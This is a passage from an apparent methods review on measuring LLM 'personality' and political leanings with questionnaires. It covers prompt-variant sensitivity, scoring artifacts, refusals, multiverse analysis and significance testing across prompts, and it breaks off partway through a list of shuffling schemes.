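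Similar model rankings on several questionnaires confirm each other less than they seem to. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, a single component accounts for 47.1% of the variance between models across 45 questionnaire scores. It partly reflects how readily a model attributes inner experience to itself and how socially desirable its answers are. Scores from an empathy questionnaire and a mindfulness questionnaire both had absolute correlations above 0.9 with this component. If two models rank in the same order on both questionnaires, the researcher may have measured the same response tendency twice.

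When comparing two particular models, the size of the gap between them matters most. The table below uses the same invented variances to show how often a study would put two models in the right order.

| True gap between the models | One prompt, one run | One prompt, ten runs | Ten prompts, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 55% | 59% | 67% |
| 0.5 points | 75% | 86% | 98% |

Ten prompts are enough for the larger gap but hardly help with the smaller one. Both kinds of gap occur between real models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles in Shao and colleagues' data, so ranking them on most traits would be little better than guessing. Kimi-K2 scored far above most other models on dominance, so a moderate prompt effect would be unlikely to reverse that order.

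Both models add noise to a comparison, so it can be noisy even if one model's answers are stable. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B each gave the same answer under almost all of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts on most items, and where the two models' answers differ, one prompt may be enough to rank them. If Yi-6B replaces either model, the number of prompts needed depends on how much Yi-6B's answers vary.

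## Is the spread measurement error or a real property of the model?

Some of the spread is measurement error and some is real, depending on which part of the prompt changed. Replacing number labels with letters doesn't change the meaning of the question, so a resulting shift in the answers is error. A new system prompt can change how the model behaves, in which case the shift may be real. How researchers score the replies adds further variation. The answers probably don't reflect a stable trait, because questionnaire scores have mostly been poor predictors of models' behaviour.

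### Four explanations and what they predict

The reliability calculations above treat the effects of individual prompts as noise that averaging removes. This makes sense only if the model has a stable trait for the average to approach. The table compares this explanation of the spread with three others.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Error around a stable trait | Averages over different sets of prompts agree, and they predict behaviour in new situations |
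| Real dependence on context | A prompt that raises a score also changes the model's behaviour in the same direction |
| A by-product of scoring | The spread shrinks when researchers interpret the same replies more accurately |
| No stable trait | Averages depend on which prompts the researcher chose, or they agree but predict nothing |

More than one explanation can be right for the same questionnaire. Labels might cause errors while system prompts cause real changes, for example.

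### Error: variation that comes from the method

Psychologists use the term "method variance" for differences in scores that come from how a trait is measured rather than from the trait itself. For example, a person who tends to agree with any statement will score too high on a questionnaire where agreement always raises the score. Schwager and colleagues apply the same idea to language models when they class the effects of switching between equivalent prompts as artifacts.

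Averaging over prompts removes a method effect only if the effect differs from prompt to prompt. If all the prompts use an agreement scale and a model tends to agree with everything, the average keeps the whole bias, so the model's score can be very stable across prompts and still be wrong.

Shared method effects can also make unrelated traits look connected. Suppose two unrelated traits each have a variance of 0.09 across models. A general tendency to agree adds the same amount to both of a model's scores, and that amount also has a variance of 0.09 across models. The two scores will then correlate at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.50. A correlation between two questionnaires is therefore weak evidence for a trait when both use the same format.

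### Context: the prompt can change who is answering

Some researchers vary the prompt because they want the answers to change. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) created 1,250 simulated respondents for each of 18 models by combining 50 short biographies with five instructions and five versions of the answer scale. One biography describes someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Each respondent completed two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, as well as 11 related tests.

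The researchers then checked, within each model, whether respondents who scored high on a trait in one questionnaire also scored high in the other. The average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o. It was about zero for three Llama 2 models without instruction training, and between 0.59 and 0.82 for the chat versions of the same models. These correlations can be calculated only if a model's answers vary across the 1,250 prompts.

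However, the spread in this design comes partly from changing the biography, which describes a new respondent, and partly from changing the answer scale, which does not. Both questionnaires used the same 1,250 combinations, so an answer scale that raised a trait's score on both would strengthen the correlation regardless of the biographies. Using a different answer scale for each questionnaire would remove that contribution.

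Serapio-García and colleagues recognised the risk of comparing questionnaires only with other questionnaires, so they also examined text the models wrote. They wrote 2,250 prompts that set a trait to one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers such as "extremely". Four models completed the questionnaire and wrote social media posts under these prompts, and separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores and the software's ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

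This is good evidence that a prompt can change a model's answers and its writing together. It is weak evidence about the model's personality without such a prompt, because the same explicit instruction shaped both. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its claim of reliable and valid measurement to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

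*The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) also treats variation between prompts as information. Its software gives models political and moral questionnaires under several personas and looks for a "center of gravity" in the answers. In one study, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok completed two authoritarianism scales under six prompts. One prompt only explained the answer scale, one told the model it had no political bias, and four described a moderately or extremely liberal or conservative American.

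Repeat runs of the same prompt were almost identical, with standard deviations often below 0.1 on a seven-point scale, so sampling randomness can't explain the much larger shifts between personas. Without a political persona, the models scored about half as high as typical people on right-wing authoritarianism. With the extremely conservative persona, their scores were unrealistically high.

The average of these results is harder to interpret, because it depends on the chosen personas. Suppose a model scores 2 under both prompts without a political persona, 1.5 and 1 as the two liberals, and 4.5 and 6.5 as the two conservatives. Its average is 2.9, but dropping the more extreme conservative lowers it to 2.2. Neither average describes the model's own tendency, because each mixes answers the model gave as different respondents. The range is more informative, because it shows how far a persona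 can move the model's score.

### Scoring: how much of the spread comes from reading the replies?

Rigid scoring can make a model seem sensitive to the prompt when it isn't. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks of questions with known correct answers, using 12 versions of the prompt. It compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a second language model, which saw the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

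On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the usual method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. With that method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between two prompts' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

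A judge isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as consistent as the judge's (0.96 for both). The problem was crude scoring, which counted correct answers as wrong when a new prompt changed their form.

Some answers changed even with careful scoring. Human annotators checked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, and 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 prompts and incorrectly under others. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a model's total accuracy, as changes in item scores can in a trait score.

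These findings also transfer only partly to questionnaires, which have no correct answers. A judge can identify that a reply disagrees with a statement, but it must also choose between "disagree" and "strongly disagree", which affects the score and could introduce new errors.

The answer format can change the model's answer as well as how a program scores it. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had used prompts designed to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues compared forced choices with short texts, such as blog posts, in which the model still had to take a side.

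GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the texts. Mistral 7B did the same for 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Scoring errors can't explain the switches to disagreement, because the classifier that labelled the texts matched human labels at least 99% of the time.

The open-ended answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Across ten versions of the open-ended prompt, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 statements, compared with 23 in the multiple-choice version. Mistral contradicted itself on 10, compared with 14. Letting models answer freely may therefore reduce the inconsistency, but Röttger and colleagues caution that the difference could arise because the models generally disagree with the statements in their open-ended answers.

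Researchers still use forced choice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the same test as a practical basis for large comparisons, and cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction on different tests. It limits its conclusions to positions on this test, which is a reasonable compromise if the research question is about which way models lean.

For personality questionnaires, the best evidence against the scoring explanation comes from Schwager and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. As noted earlier, its answers shifted by about 0.6 points between equivalent prompts, although nearly all its probability was on valid answers. The same holds for Qwen3-14B. Both models put less than 2.2% of their probability on invalid answers. Even if all of that probability belonged at the opposite end of the five-point scale, it would change the mean score for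 each prompt by at most 0.022 × 4 = 0.09 points and the difference between two prompts by at most 0.18, leaving at least 0.4 points of the shift unexplained.

This rules out invalid answers as the main cause in those two models, but it does not rule out a mismatch between label probabilities and written answers. Schwager and colleagues note that repeatedly sampling written answers would test for such a mismatch, but they did not do so.

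### Is a steadier measure more valid?

The activation-based method in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* gives steadier scores than questionnaires. To measure extraversion, the researchers prompt the model to behave in an outgoing way, in a reserved way and neutrally. They average the activations in each condition and draw a line from the reserved average to the outgoing one. The weight w is the neutral average's position along this line, from 0 at the reserved end to 1 at the outgoing end.

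To turn the weight into a score, another language model rates the outgoing and reserved replies for extraversion from 0 to 100:

trait score = reserved rating + w × (outgoing rating − reserved rating)

If the ratings are 20 and 90 and w is 0.4, the score is 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48.

The table shows extraversion scores for two models, as averages and standard deviations over ten sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
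|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
| Rated open-ended answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

The activation scores separate the two models clearly, but the methods rank them differently on extraversion. Llama scores higher on the questionnaires and the activation measure, while Qwen scores higher on the open-ended answers. Low spread doesn't show which ranking is right.

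Some of the stability follows from the procedure. The weight comes from activations averaged over many inputs, and the two ratings describe replies to prompts for opposite extremes. The method therefore measures where the neutral condition falls between two instructed personalities, which may not be what a questionnaire measures. The paper's main claim is lower variance across prompts, and it does not claim that the absolute scores are free of the judge's bias. To show that the measure is also more valid, researchers would need to test whether it predicts behaviour not used to construct it.

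### Refusals are a separate outcome

Refusals are hard to include in a measure of spread because they are neither stable scores nor random noise. Suppose a model answers 4 under six prompts and refuses under four. Dropping the refusals gives a standard deviation of 0, so the model looks perfectly stable. Replacing them with the scale midpoint, 3, gives a standard deviation of 0.49. Neither figure shows the main finding, that the prompt determined whether the model answered.

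"No valid answer" can also mean several things. When Röttger and colleagues did not force a choice, even the most compliant of their ten models gave an invalid answer to about a quarter of the statements, and four models never gave a valid one. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies they examined, the model said that it could not express an opinion, but only six were outright refusals. 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 22 for one side.

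Most of these models therefore gave answers that the questionnaire had no option for. A model that argues for both sides under every prompt is behaving consistently, even though its answers have no score. Forcing it to choose produces a score, but that score describes how the model behaves when forced.

Researchers should report how often each prompt produces a refusal, a neutral reply or an unreadable answer, and calculate the spread of the valid scores separately. How often models give usable replies also depends on the questions. Contreras used items written for language models and got usable replies from 25 models 99.96% of the time.

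### Do the scores predict behaviour?

The best way to tell the explanations apart is to observe what models do outside the questionnaire. Contreras compared models' descriptions of their own habits with 151 people's ratings of their replies to ordinary user requests. The average correlation across five traits was 0.09. Human raters and language-model judges agreed much better with each other (0.51), so noise in the ratings alone does not explain the low correlation. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-descriptions and human ratings, although the uncertainty range included zero.

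Contreras averaged over 30 repeat runs but not over different prompts, so errors specific to his prompt could have weakened the correlation, though the true correlation is probably not strong. If the scores had a reliability of 0.50 across prompts, correcting for that and for the human ratings' average reliability of 0.44 would raise the correlation from 0.09 to only 0.09 / √(0.50 × 0.44) = 0.19.

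Self-reports can predict behaviour poorly even when the questions closely match the behaviour. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, rewrote questionnaire items as statements about the advice a model gives, then built realistic scenarios from the same statements. The 25 models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions.

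The models nevertheless gave consistent advice. In scenarios that divided people almost evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of repeated replies on average. So a model can behave consistently in ways that its self-description does not capture. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, and the repeated replies came from the same prompt, so this consistency may not extend to other wordings.

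Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether answers and behaviour change together within each of 11 models. They varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire framing. Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's views), with correlations of at most 0.07. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better, with an average correlation of 0.40.

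Much of that link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the researchers used separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation, so the questionnaire had been influencing their behaviour. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B showed a clearly positive link across the tasks as a whole.

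Personas did not restore the link in any of the other nine models, although they generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations. The result for social media posts was strong, perhaps because those prompts named the trait and its level directly. A character description can apparently change a model's self-reports without a matching change in its behavior.

Other contexts would test the dependence explanation more fairly. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measures personality under a neutral prompt and again after adding a situation (such as a party or a workplace) or a life event (such as divorce or graduation). If adding a party raises a model's extraversion score, researchers could check whether the model also starts more conversations at a simulated party. Matching changes would point to real dependence on context, while a change in the score alone would suggest error or role-play confined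 to the questionnaire.

None of these studies averages questionnaire scores over many equivalent prompts and then tests those averages against behaviour in new conversations. Researchers could give the same models two separate sets of prompts and compare how the models rank on each. If the rankings disagreed even with many prompts in each set, there would be little evidence of a stable trait. If they agreed and also predicted behaviour, the prompt effects would look like error around a real tendency. If they agreed but didn't predict behaviour, they would show only a stable way of answering questionnaires, which is the pattern Contreras found with repeat runs of one prompt.

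## Which prompt variants belong in the set?

For most questions about a model's score, the set should contain only prompts that ask the same question of the same respondent. Without this rule, a researcher can produce almost any spread in scores. Adding twenty trivial rewordings that hardly affect the answers will shrink the standard deviation, and adding one prompt that the model misreads can greatly increase it. Whether two prompts are equivalent depends on the research question, so a variant can belong in one multiverse and not in another.

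### How padding can hide a real effect

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation raised depression, with a standardised effect of 0.20. They then built a multiverse mechanically by combining 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median effect over the 1,216 specifications was 0.01, so a reader would have concluded that inflammation hardly matters. When they kept only the choices they could justify, six specifications remained, with effects between 0.14 and 0.16. These effects are below 0.20 because the simulated markers measure inflammation imperfectly.

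Specifications with an unjustified option soon outnumber those without one, because each added choice multiplies the number of combinations. If a researcher treats five yes-or-no choices as arbitrary when one option is actually better each time, only one of the 2⁵ = 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option throughout. With three options per choice, it is one in 243 (0.4%). Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore tell researchers to resist the feeling that six specifications are too few to be credible.

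### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Their remedy is to sort every choice into one of three types before running the analysis:

- **Equivalent:** there is good reason to expect that the options measure the same thing about equally well. These options belong together in one multiverse.
- **Non-equivalent:** some options are clearly better, or they answer a different question. The researcher leaves out the worse options or analyses them separately.
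- **Uncertain:** nobody knows enough to say. The researcher runs a separate, exploratory analysis for each option.

In the simulation, controlling for fatigue was an uncertain choice because the right decision depended on whether fatigue causes depression or results from it. The median effect was 0.15 without the control and −0.02 with it, so an average of the two would not estimate the effect under either theory.

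Prompt variants, like other analysis options, can be non-equivalent in three ways. One variant may measure the trait less well than another, for example because it uses labels that a small model can't follow. It may measure a different quantity, as when a persona replaces the respondent. Or it may be less precise, as when a system prompt makes the model refuse half the items, so that the trait score is based on fewer answers.

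Unlike equivalent statistical analyses of human data, which should give nearly the same result, equivalent prompts often give different results, and a prompt multiverse measures that difference. A researcher who drops prompts because their scores look unusual removes the variation under study. Schwager and colleagues point out that prompts indistinguishable to a model would produce identical answers, leaving no variation to measure.

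The evidence that prompts are equivalent therefore cannot come from the trait scores. In the simulation, Del Giudice and Gangestad judged a doubtful marker of inflammation by its correlations with the other markers and related variables, not with the outcome, depression. Before calculating any trait score, a researcher can ask people whether two versions of a prompt mean the same thing and count how many of the model's replies to each are readable.

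### Sorting common prompt changes

The table applies this scheme to six changes. The answers differ between studies of a model's own answers and studies that simulate people.

| Change to the prompt | Model's own answers | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Letters instead of numbers as labels | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Paraphrased items | Equivalent if people agree that the meaning is the same | Non-equivalent if the human data come from the original wording |
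| "Answer as a human" | Non-equivalent | Part of the task, so every prompt needs it |
| Warm tone | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Role-play persona | Non-equivalent | Equivalent only to rewordings of the same persona |
| Another language | Uncertain | Uncertain, or non-equivalent if the language suggests different people |

Answer labels are the clearest case of a variant that belongs in the set. Lin treats them, along with the direction of the scale, as surface features. If changing them changes the score, the questionnaire fails a test of parallel-forms reliability, which requires two versions of a questionnaire to give the same result.

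Instructions can overlap with questionnaire items even when they look equally safe to vary. Schwager and colleagues call the equivalence of their instructions close to definitional, but one instruction, as noted earlier, included an example that resembles an extraversion item. Researchers need to read each instruction for such overlap.

Tone is harder to classify. Nguyen and Ahmad's survey used friendly and combative system prompts without changing the questions, but a demand for a direct answer could discourage moderate answers. This shift could be an error or a real change in how the model behaves, so each tone should have its own specification curve.

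Prompts that look like rewordings of each other can describe different respondents. Nguyen and Ahmad treat "a typical individual" and "a world citizen" as interchangeable in their system prompts, but the two might well answer the survey's question about national pride differently.

Researchers have differed on whether to treat language as another prompt variant. Huang's group crossed ten languages with their other variants, while Shao and colleagues compared prompts only within the same language. Comparing within a language is safer because a translation can alter an item, and a model may really give different answers in another language. Nguyen and Ahmad used only English, which rules out translation as the cause of differences between models but leaves open whether models built for Chinese or Arabic would answer differently in those languages.

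### The "importance of God" item

Nguyen and Ahmad's survey includes a question about how important God is. AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, sometimes refused to answer it, so in an earlier run the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead. With that wording, the item was the least reliable of the ten. Its median noise-to-signal ratio (the noise in a model's answers divided by the differences between models) was 1.45, and its highest was 7.31. When the researchers restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the item became the sixth most reliable.

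The two medians fall on either side of Nguyen and Ahmad's threshold of 1, so a change made for convenience altered the verdict on the item.

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the rewording had hidden AceGPT's refusals. They also argue that such shortcuts move the problem to another item, since the abortion question then became the least reliable. Neither point is fully convincing. Refusals by one model would rarely move the median of twelve models by 0.5, and the abortion question could have become the least reliable simply because the question about God had improved. "The role of God" may also be vaguer, since it could refer to private life or to society, and the models may have interpreted it differently from prompt to prompt. On any of these explanations, the two wordings weren't equivalent.

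*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses a similar survey but takes the opposite approach, giving each item 6 to 20 paraphrases, such as "How much does family matter in your life?", and combining the answers into one distribution. Some models' answers changed even with the capitalisation of "God", which is a reason not to rely on a single wording. But the people in the human survey answered the original question. If most of the paraphrases shift its meaning in the same direction, the models and the people have answered slightly different questions.

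Comparisons with human data are better when researchers keep the original items and vary the rest of the prompt. Paraphrases are more useful for comparing models only with each other, because every model can answer every version.

### What is the multiverse for?

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman distinguish three purposes for a multiverse analysis: criticising a finding, persuading sceptics, and drawing conclusions when the right analysis is uncertain. Each purpose requires a different set of prompt variants.

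Which prompts belong in the set depends on what the analysis is for. A critic who wants to know what else researchers could have reported instead of a published extraversion score can include any prompt they might plausibly have used, even one that asks a slightly different question. A researcher who wants to estimate the model's extraversion needs prompts that all target the same quantity. Someone who wants to persuade sceptics needs a set they accept, which can be difficult. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over teenagers' well-being and digital technology in which two teams ran specification curves on the same datasets. One concluded that any association was small, and the other found a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media.

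Rohrer and colleagues also doubt that sorting choices into types will settle such disputes. They expect uncertain choices to be common, and warn that researchers might call options equivalent because doing so supports their result. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must justify each decision in writing. Researchers still have to use judgement, but a critic can then challenge a particular decision and rerun the analysis without the variants in question.

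Short et al. make a related distinction between defensible specifications, each of which reviewers would accept as the only one in a paper, and equivalent specifications, which a researcher could swap for one another. Defensible specifications suit a study of why published results disagree, and equivalent ones suit a claim about a single trait.

### Three working rules

Schwager and colleagues included prompt variants that "researchers might realistically design". This rule suits the critic's question of how far published scores could depend on the prompt. But it also makes the set depend on current habits, and researchers can apply the rule loosely. For example, Schwager and colleagues' label sets include x1 to x5, which they describe as an arbitrary baseline and which few researchers would choose for a real questionnaire.

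*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a stricter rule. All variants must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. This suits estimates of a score or of the difference between two models. Applied literally to a questionnaire, the rule would exclude paraphrased items and perhaps a switch from numbers to letters, so mainly the wording of the instruction and system prompt could vary. A reasonable compromise is to treat answer labels as a separate dimension, so readers can see the results with and without the label variants.

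The choice between these two rules can change the result. Messing tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. A fifth prompt had left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If Messing had kept that prompt and counted those replies as wrong, prompt effects would have made up 70% of the variance.

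A researcher could easily write the fifth prompt by accident, so it arguably belongs in a study of what can go wrong in practice. It doesn't belong in an estimate of how well the models know the answers, and the figures of 2.7% and 70% measure different things.

Another rule is to take the prompts from actual use. Messing recommends a small pilot study of the factors that vary in deployment. For a questionnaire, these could be the system prompts of products that run on the model. The prompts need not be equivalent, because the aim is to describe how the model answers where people use it. If a customer-service prompt makes the model more agreeable, that effect is part of the result. This rule suits predictions about a deployed model, but it can't separate measurement error from real changes in behaviour.

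### Where to find variants

Many researchers copy prompts from earlier papers. This makes each variant easy to defend, but published prompts often derive from the same earlier prompt and tend to differ in several ways at once. The original reasons for choosing them may also be weak. *Validating LLMs in social science* found that researchers publishing in leading journals mainly justified prompts by citing guidelines for human annotators or earlier literature, or by running small tests. Such tests find only the best prompt in a limited and arbitrary set.

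A language model can write many more variants, but people need to check them. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase the instructions for tasks from two benchmarks. Human checkers accepted 90% of about 2,400 paraphrases for the first benchmark and 84% of about 2,600 for the second. On the first benchmark, the acceptance rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on which of three methods was used to generate the paraphrases.

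Mizrahi and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks with known answers and concluded that manual checking was unnecessary for that purpose. Questionnaires need more care, because a paraphrase that changes "often" to "sometimes" still reads like a good item but should receive a different answer. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but changes this subtle are the hardest for checkers to notice.

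Small edits to a prompt can have large effects even when the meaning stays the same. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. These are old models, but the example shows why researchers can't assume that similar prompts will give similar results.

Researchers can vary formatting more systematically. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats by varying details such as capital letters, the punctuation after a field name, the spacing between fields and the style of option labels. Other rules exclude unnatural combinations, such as line breaks inside fields that all sit on one line. Because the words stay the same, it is easy to defend treating the formats as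 equivalent. A computer can also draw formats at random, so the researcher's preferences don't influence the selection. However, the grammar can't supply different instructions or items, so a questionnaire study would need to combine it with paraphrases.

### Crossing, sampling or changing one thing at a time

Suppose a researcher has four dimensions with five variants each. Three designs are possible:

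| Design | Specifications | What it reveals about interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 625 | All of them |
| Random sample of 100 combinations | 100 | Rough estimates for pairs of dimensions |
| One change at a time from a single starting prompt | 17 | None |

In the random sample, each variant appears about 20 times, which is enough for a useful average. Each pair of variants from different dimensions appears about four times. Each combination of three appears less than once on average, so the sample provides little information about interactions among three dimensions.

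The smallest design, which changes one thing at a time, misses the largest of the eight differences in the invented comparison of models A and B. With no system prompt, the "applies to you" instruction and number labels, A scores 0.2 higher than B. Adding the helpful-assistant prompt raises the difference to 0.5, and changing only the instruction raises it to 0.4. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would give a difference of 0.7, but the full design gives 0.9.

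The error can be much worse. If letter labels changed the scores only in combination with one instruction, a researcher who started from the other instruction would report that labels don't matter. Changing one thing at a time can still find broken variants in relatively few runs, and repeating it from several random starting prompts makes missing an interaction less likely. For the main analysis, a random sample of combinations is usually the best choice when there are too many to run them all.

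A random sample of prompts understates the full range of scores. Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats per task and call the gap between the best and worst scores a lower bound, because more draws can only widen it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten prompts and 5.0 with a hundred. Standard deviations are therefore better than ranges for comparing studies that use different numbers of prompts.

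Sclar and colleagues also built an algorithm that searches for the best and worst formats. Among 320 formats for GPT-3.5-Turbo, it found a median accuracy difference between them of 6.4 percentage points across 53 tasks, and a difference of 56 points on one task. This kind of search finds extremes efficiently, but it tests promising formats more often than others. The formats it tests most are not a random sample, so their average doesn't describe the typical prompt.

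### Weighting similar prompts

In an unweighted curve, ten near-identical paraphrases of an instruction together get ten times the weight of a single distinct instruction. Suppose a model's extraversion score is 3.9 under ten paraphrases of one instruction, and 3.3 and 3.0 under two quite different instructions. The unweighted mean is 3.78, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If the ten paraphrases together get the same weight as each of the other two instructions, the mean falls to 3.40 and the standard deviation rises to 0.37. The duplicates moved the average towards their own score and made the model look more stable.

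Giving each group of similar prompts the same total weight is a sensible default, but the researcher has to define the groups. Similar wording is an imperfect guide, as the effect of replacing "excludes" shows, and grouping prompts by their scores would again let the results influence the set. The researcher can instead group prompts by origin, for example by putting all paraphrases of one published instruction together, and then report how similar the answers were within each group. Short et al. also recommend reporting this similarity.

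Weighting the prompts doesn't usually turn the curve into a probability distribution. Prompts from actual use are an exception because they come from a real population. If a researcher weights them by how often people use them, "A scores higher in 75% of cases" can be taken literally. Rohrer and colleagues describe an alternative that counts every result from a justified specification as possible, however rarely it occurs. Duplicate prompts don't affect this reading, but a single unjustified prompt can widen the range of possible results.

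### A short procedure

1. Write down the claim, including who is answering, in which language, and whether human data are part of the comparison.
2. Collect candidate variants and record where each came from.
3. Label each one equivalent, non-equivalent or uncertain, with a reason, before calculating any trait scores.
4. Run a small pilot to find variants that produce unreadable replies, and repair or exclude them.
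5. Cross the equivalent variants, or draw combinations at random if there are too many.
6. Plot a separate curve for each uncertain option.
7. Give groups of similar prompts equal weight, and show the unweighted result as well.

This procedure changes the conclusion about models A and B. The labels and the two instructions are equivalent, but the helpful-assistant prompt is uncertain because it might change how the models behave. The eight specifications therefore form two curves, one with the assistant prompt and one without. With the prompt, A scores higher in all four specifications, and the median difference is 0.4. Without it, A scores higher in two of the four, and the median difference is 0.05. The single curve, with six positive differences out of eight and a median of 0.25, didn't show that the difference was consistent only with the assistant prompt.

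## How can a difference be tested across many prompts, and how many are enough?

Researchers can test a difference between two models by counting each prompt as one observation, however many answers it produced. With fewer than six unrelated prompts, a two-sided test of this kind can't give a p value below 0.05. The p value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. To detect a gap of 0.25 points, like the one between models A and B in the invented example, a study would need about 20 unrelated prompts.

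### Why thousands of answers can be weak evidence

All the answers to one prompt share the shift that the prompt causes. Suppose that two models complete a questionnaire 125 times under each of eight unrelated prompts, which gives 1,000 differences between their trait scores. These differences still contain the model-by-prompt interaction and the repeat-run noise. With the variances from the earlier ranking example (0.09 and 0.18), the average difference has a standard error of

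√(2 × 0.09/8 + 2 × 0.18/1,000) = 0.15

Treating the 1,000 differences as independent would instead give a standard error of √(2 × 0.27/1,000) = 0.023. If the two models were equal on average over all suitable prompts, a test at the 5% level using that standard error would still find a difference about 76% of the time. The 1,000 differences contain about as much information as 24 differences, each from a new prompt, and more runs of the same eight prompts would add little.

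Running each prompt more times makes a test better at detecting the effects of particular prompts. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". (One description of the experiment words the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the full stops may not have been the only change.) The model said yes 87.0% of the time to one question and 94.8% to the other. With 168,700 runs of each, the p value was close to 0, and a few hundred runs would usually have been enough to find a difference of that size. The difference is real, but it doesn't matter to someone asking about Fisher. Acharyya and colleagues therefore compare a new question with a set of equivalent questions, and report a difference only if the answers to the new question are far from the answers to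 every question in the set.

### The joint test for a whole curve

The specifications in an ordinary specification curve also overlap, so no simple formula gives a p value for the curve. Simonsohn and colleagues solve this by creating data in which the effect is absent. In the hurricane study, they shuffled the names among the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths but keeps everything else about the data. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset, producing curves that could arise if names had no effect.

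They then compared the real curve with the shuffled ones on the median effect, the share of results with the same sign, and the share that are also statistically significant. In the real data, 37 specifications were significant. At least 37 were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the p value is 0.85.

Agreement among all the results can be weak evidence, as a second example shows. In a field experiment, employers received fictitious CVs with either distinctively Black names or other names. All 90 specifications found fewer callbacks for the Black names, but the p value for this agreement was 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so all 90 results must also have had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. The evidence for discrimination comes from the size of the effect, since a median callback rate 3.1 percentage points lower would be very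 unlikely by chance (p < 0.002).

The joint test can be reliable even when the individual analyses are not. In a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues, single regressions found a nonexistent effect more than 40% of the time because the data violated their assumptions. The joint test found one about 5% of the time, as it should. But because it tests the whole curve at once, it can show that some specification has an effect without identifying which, as Vesely and Andreella (2026) point out in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*. They offer a method that corrects the p value of each specification separately.

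### What to shuffle when the data are model answers

For a comparison of two models, the counterpart of the hurricane's name is the label that marks a score as A's or B's. There are at least three ways to break the link between labels and scores, and they test different claims:

- **Swapping single answers within a prompt** tests whether the two models answer that prompt in the same way. With enough runs, almost any two models will fail this test, even if their scores are equal on average over many prompts.
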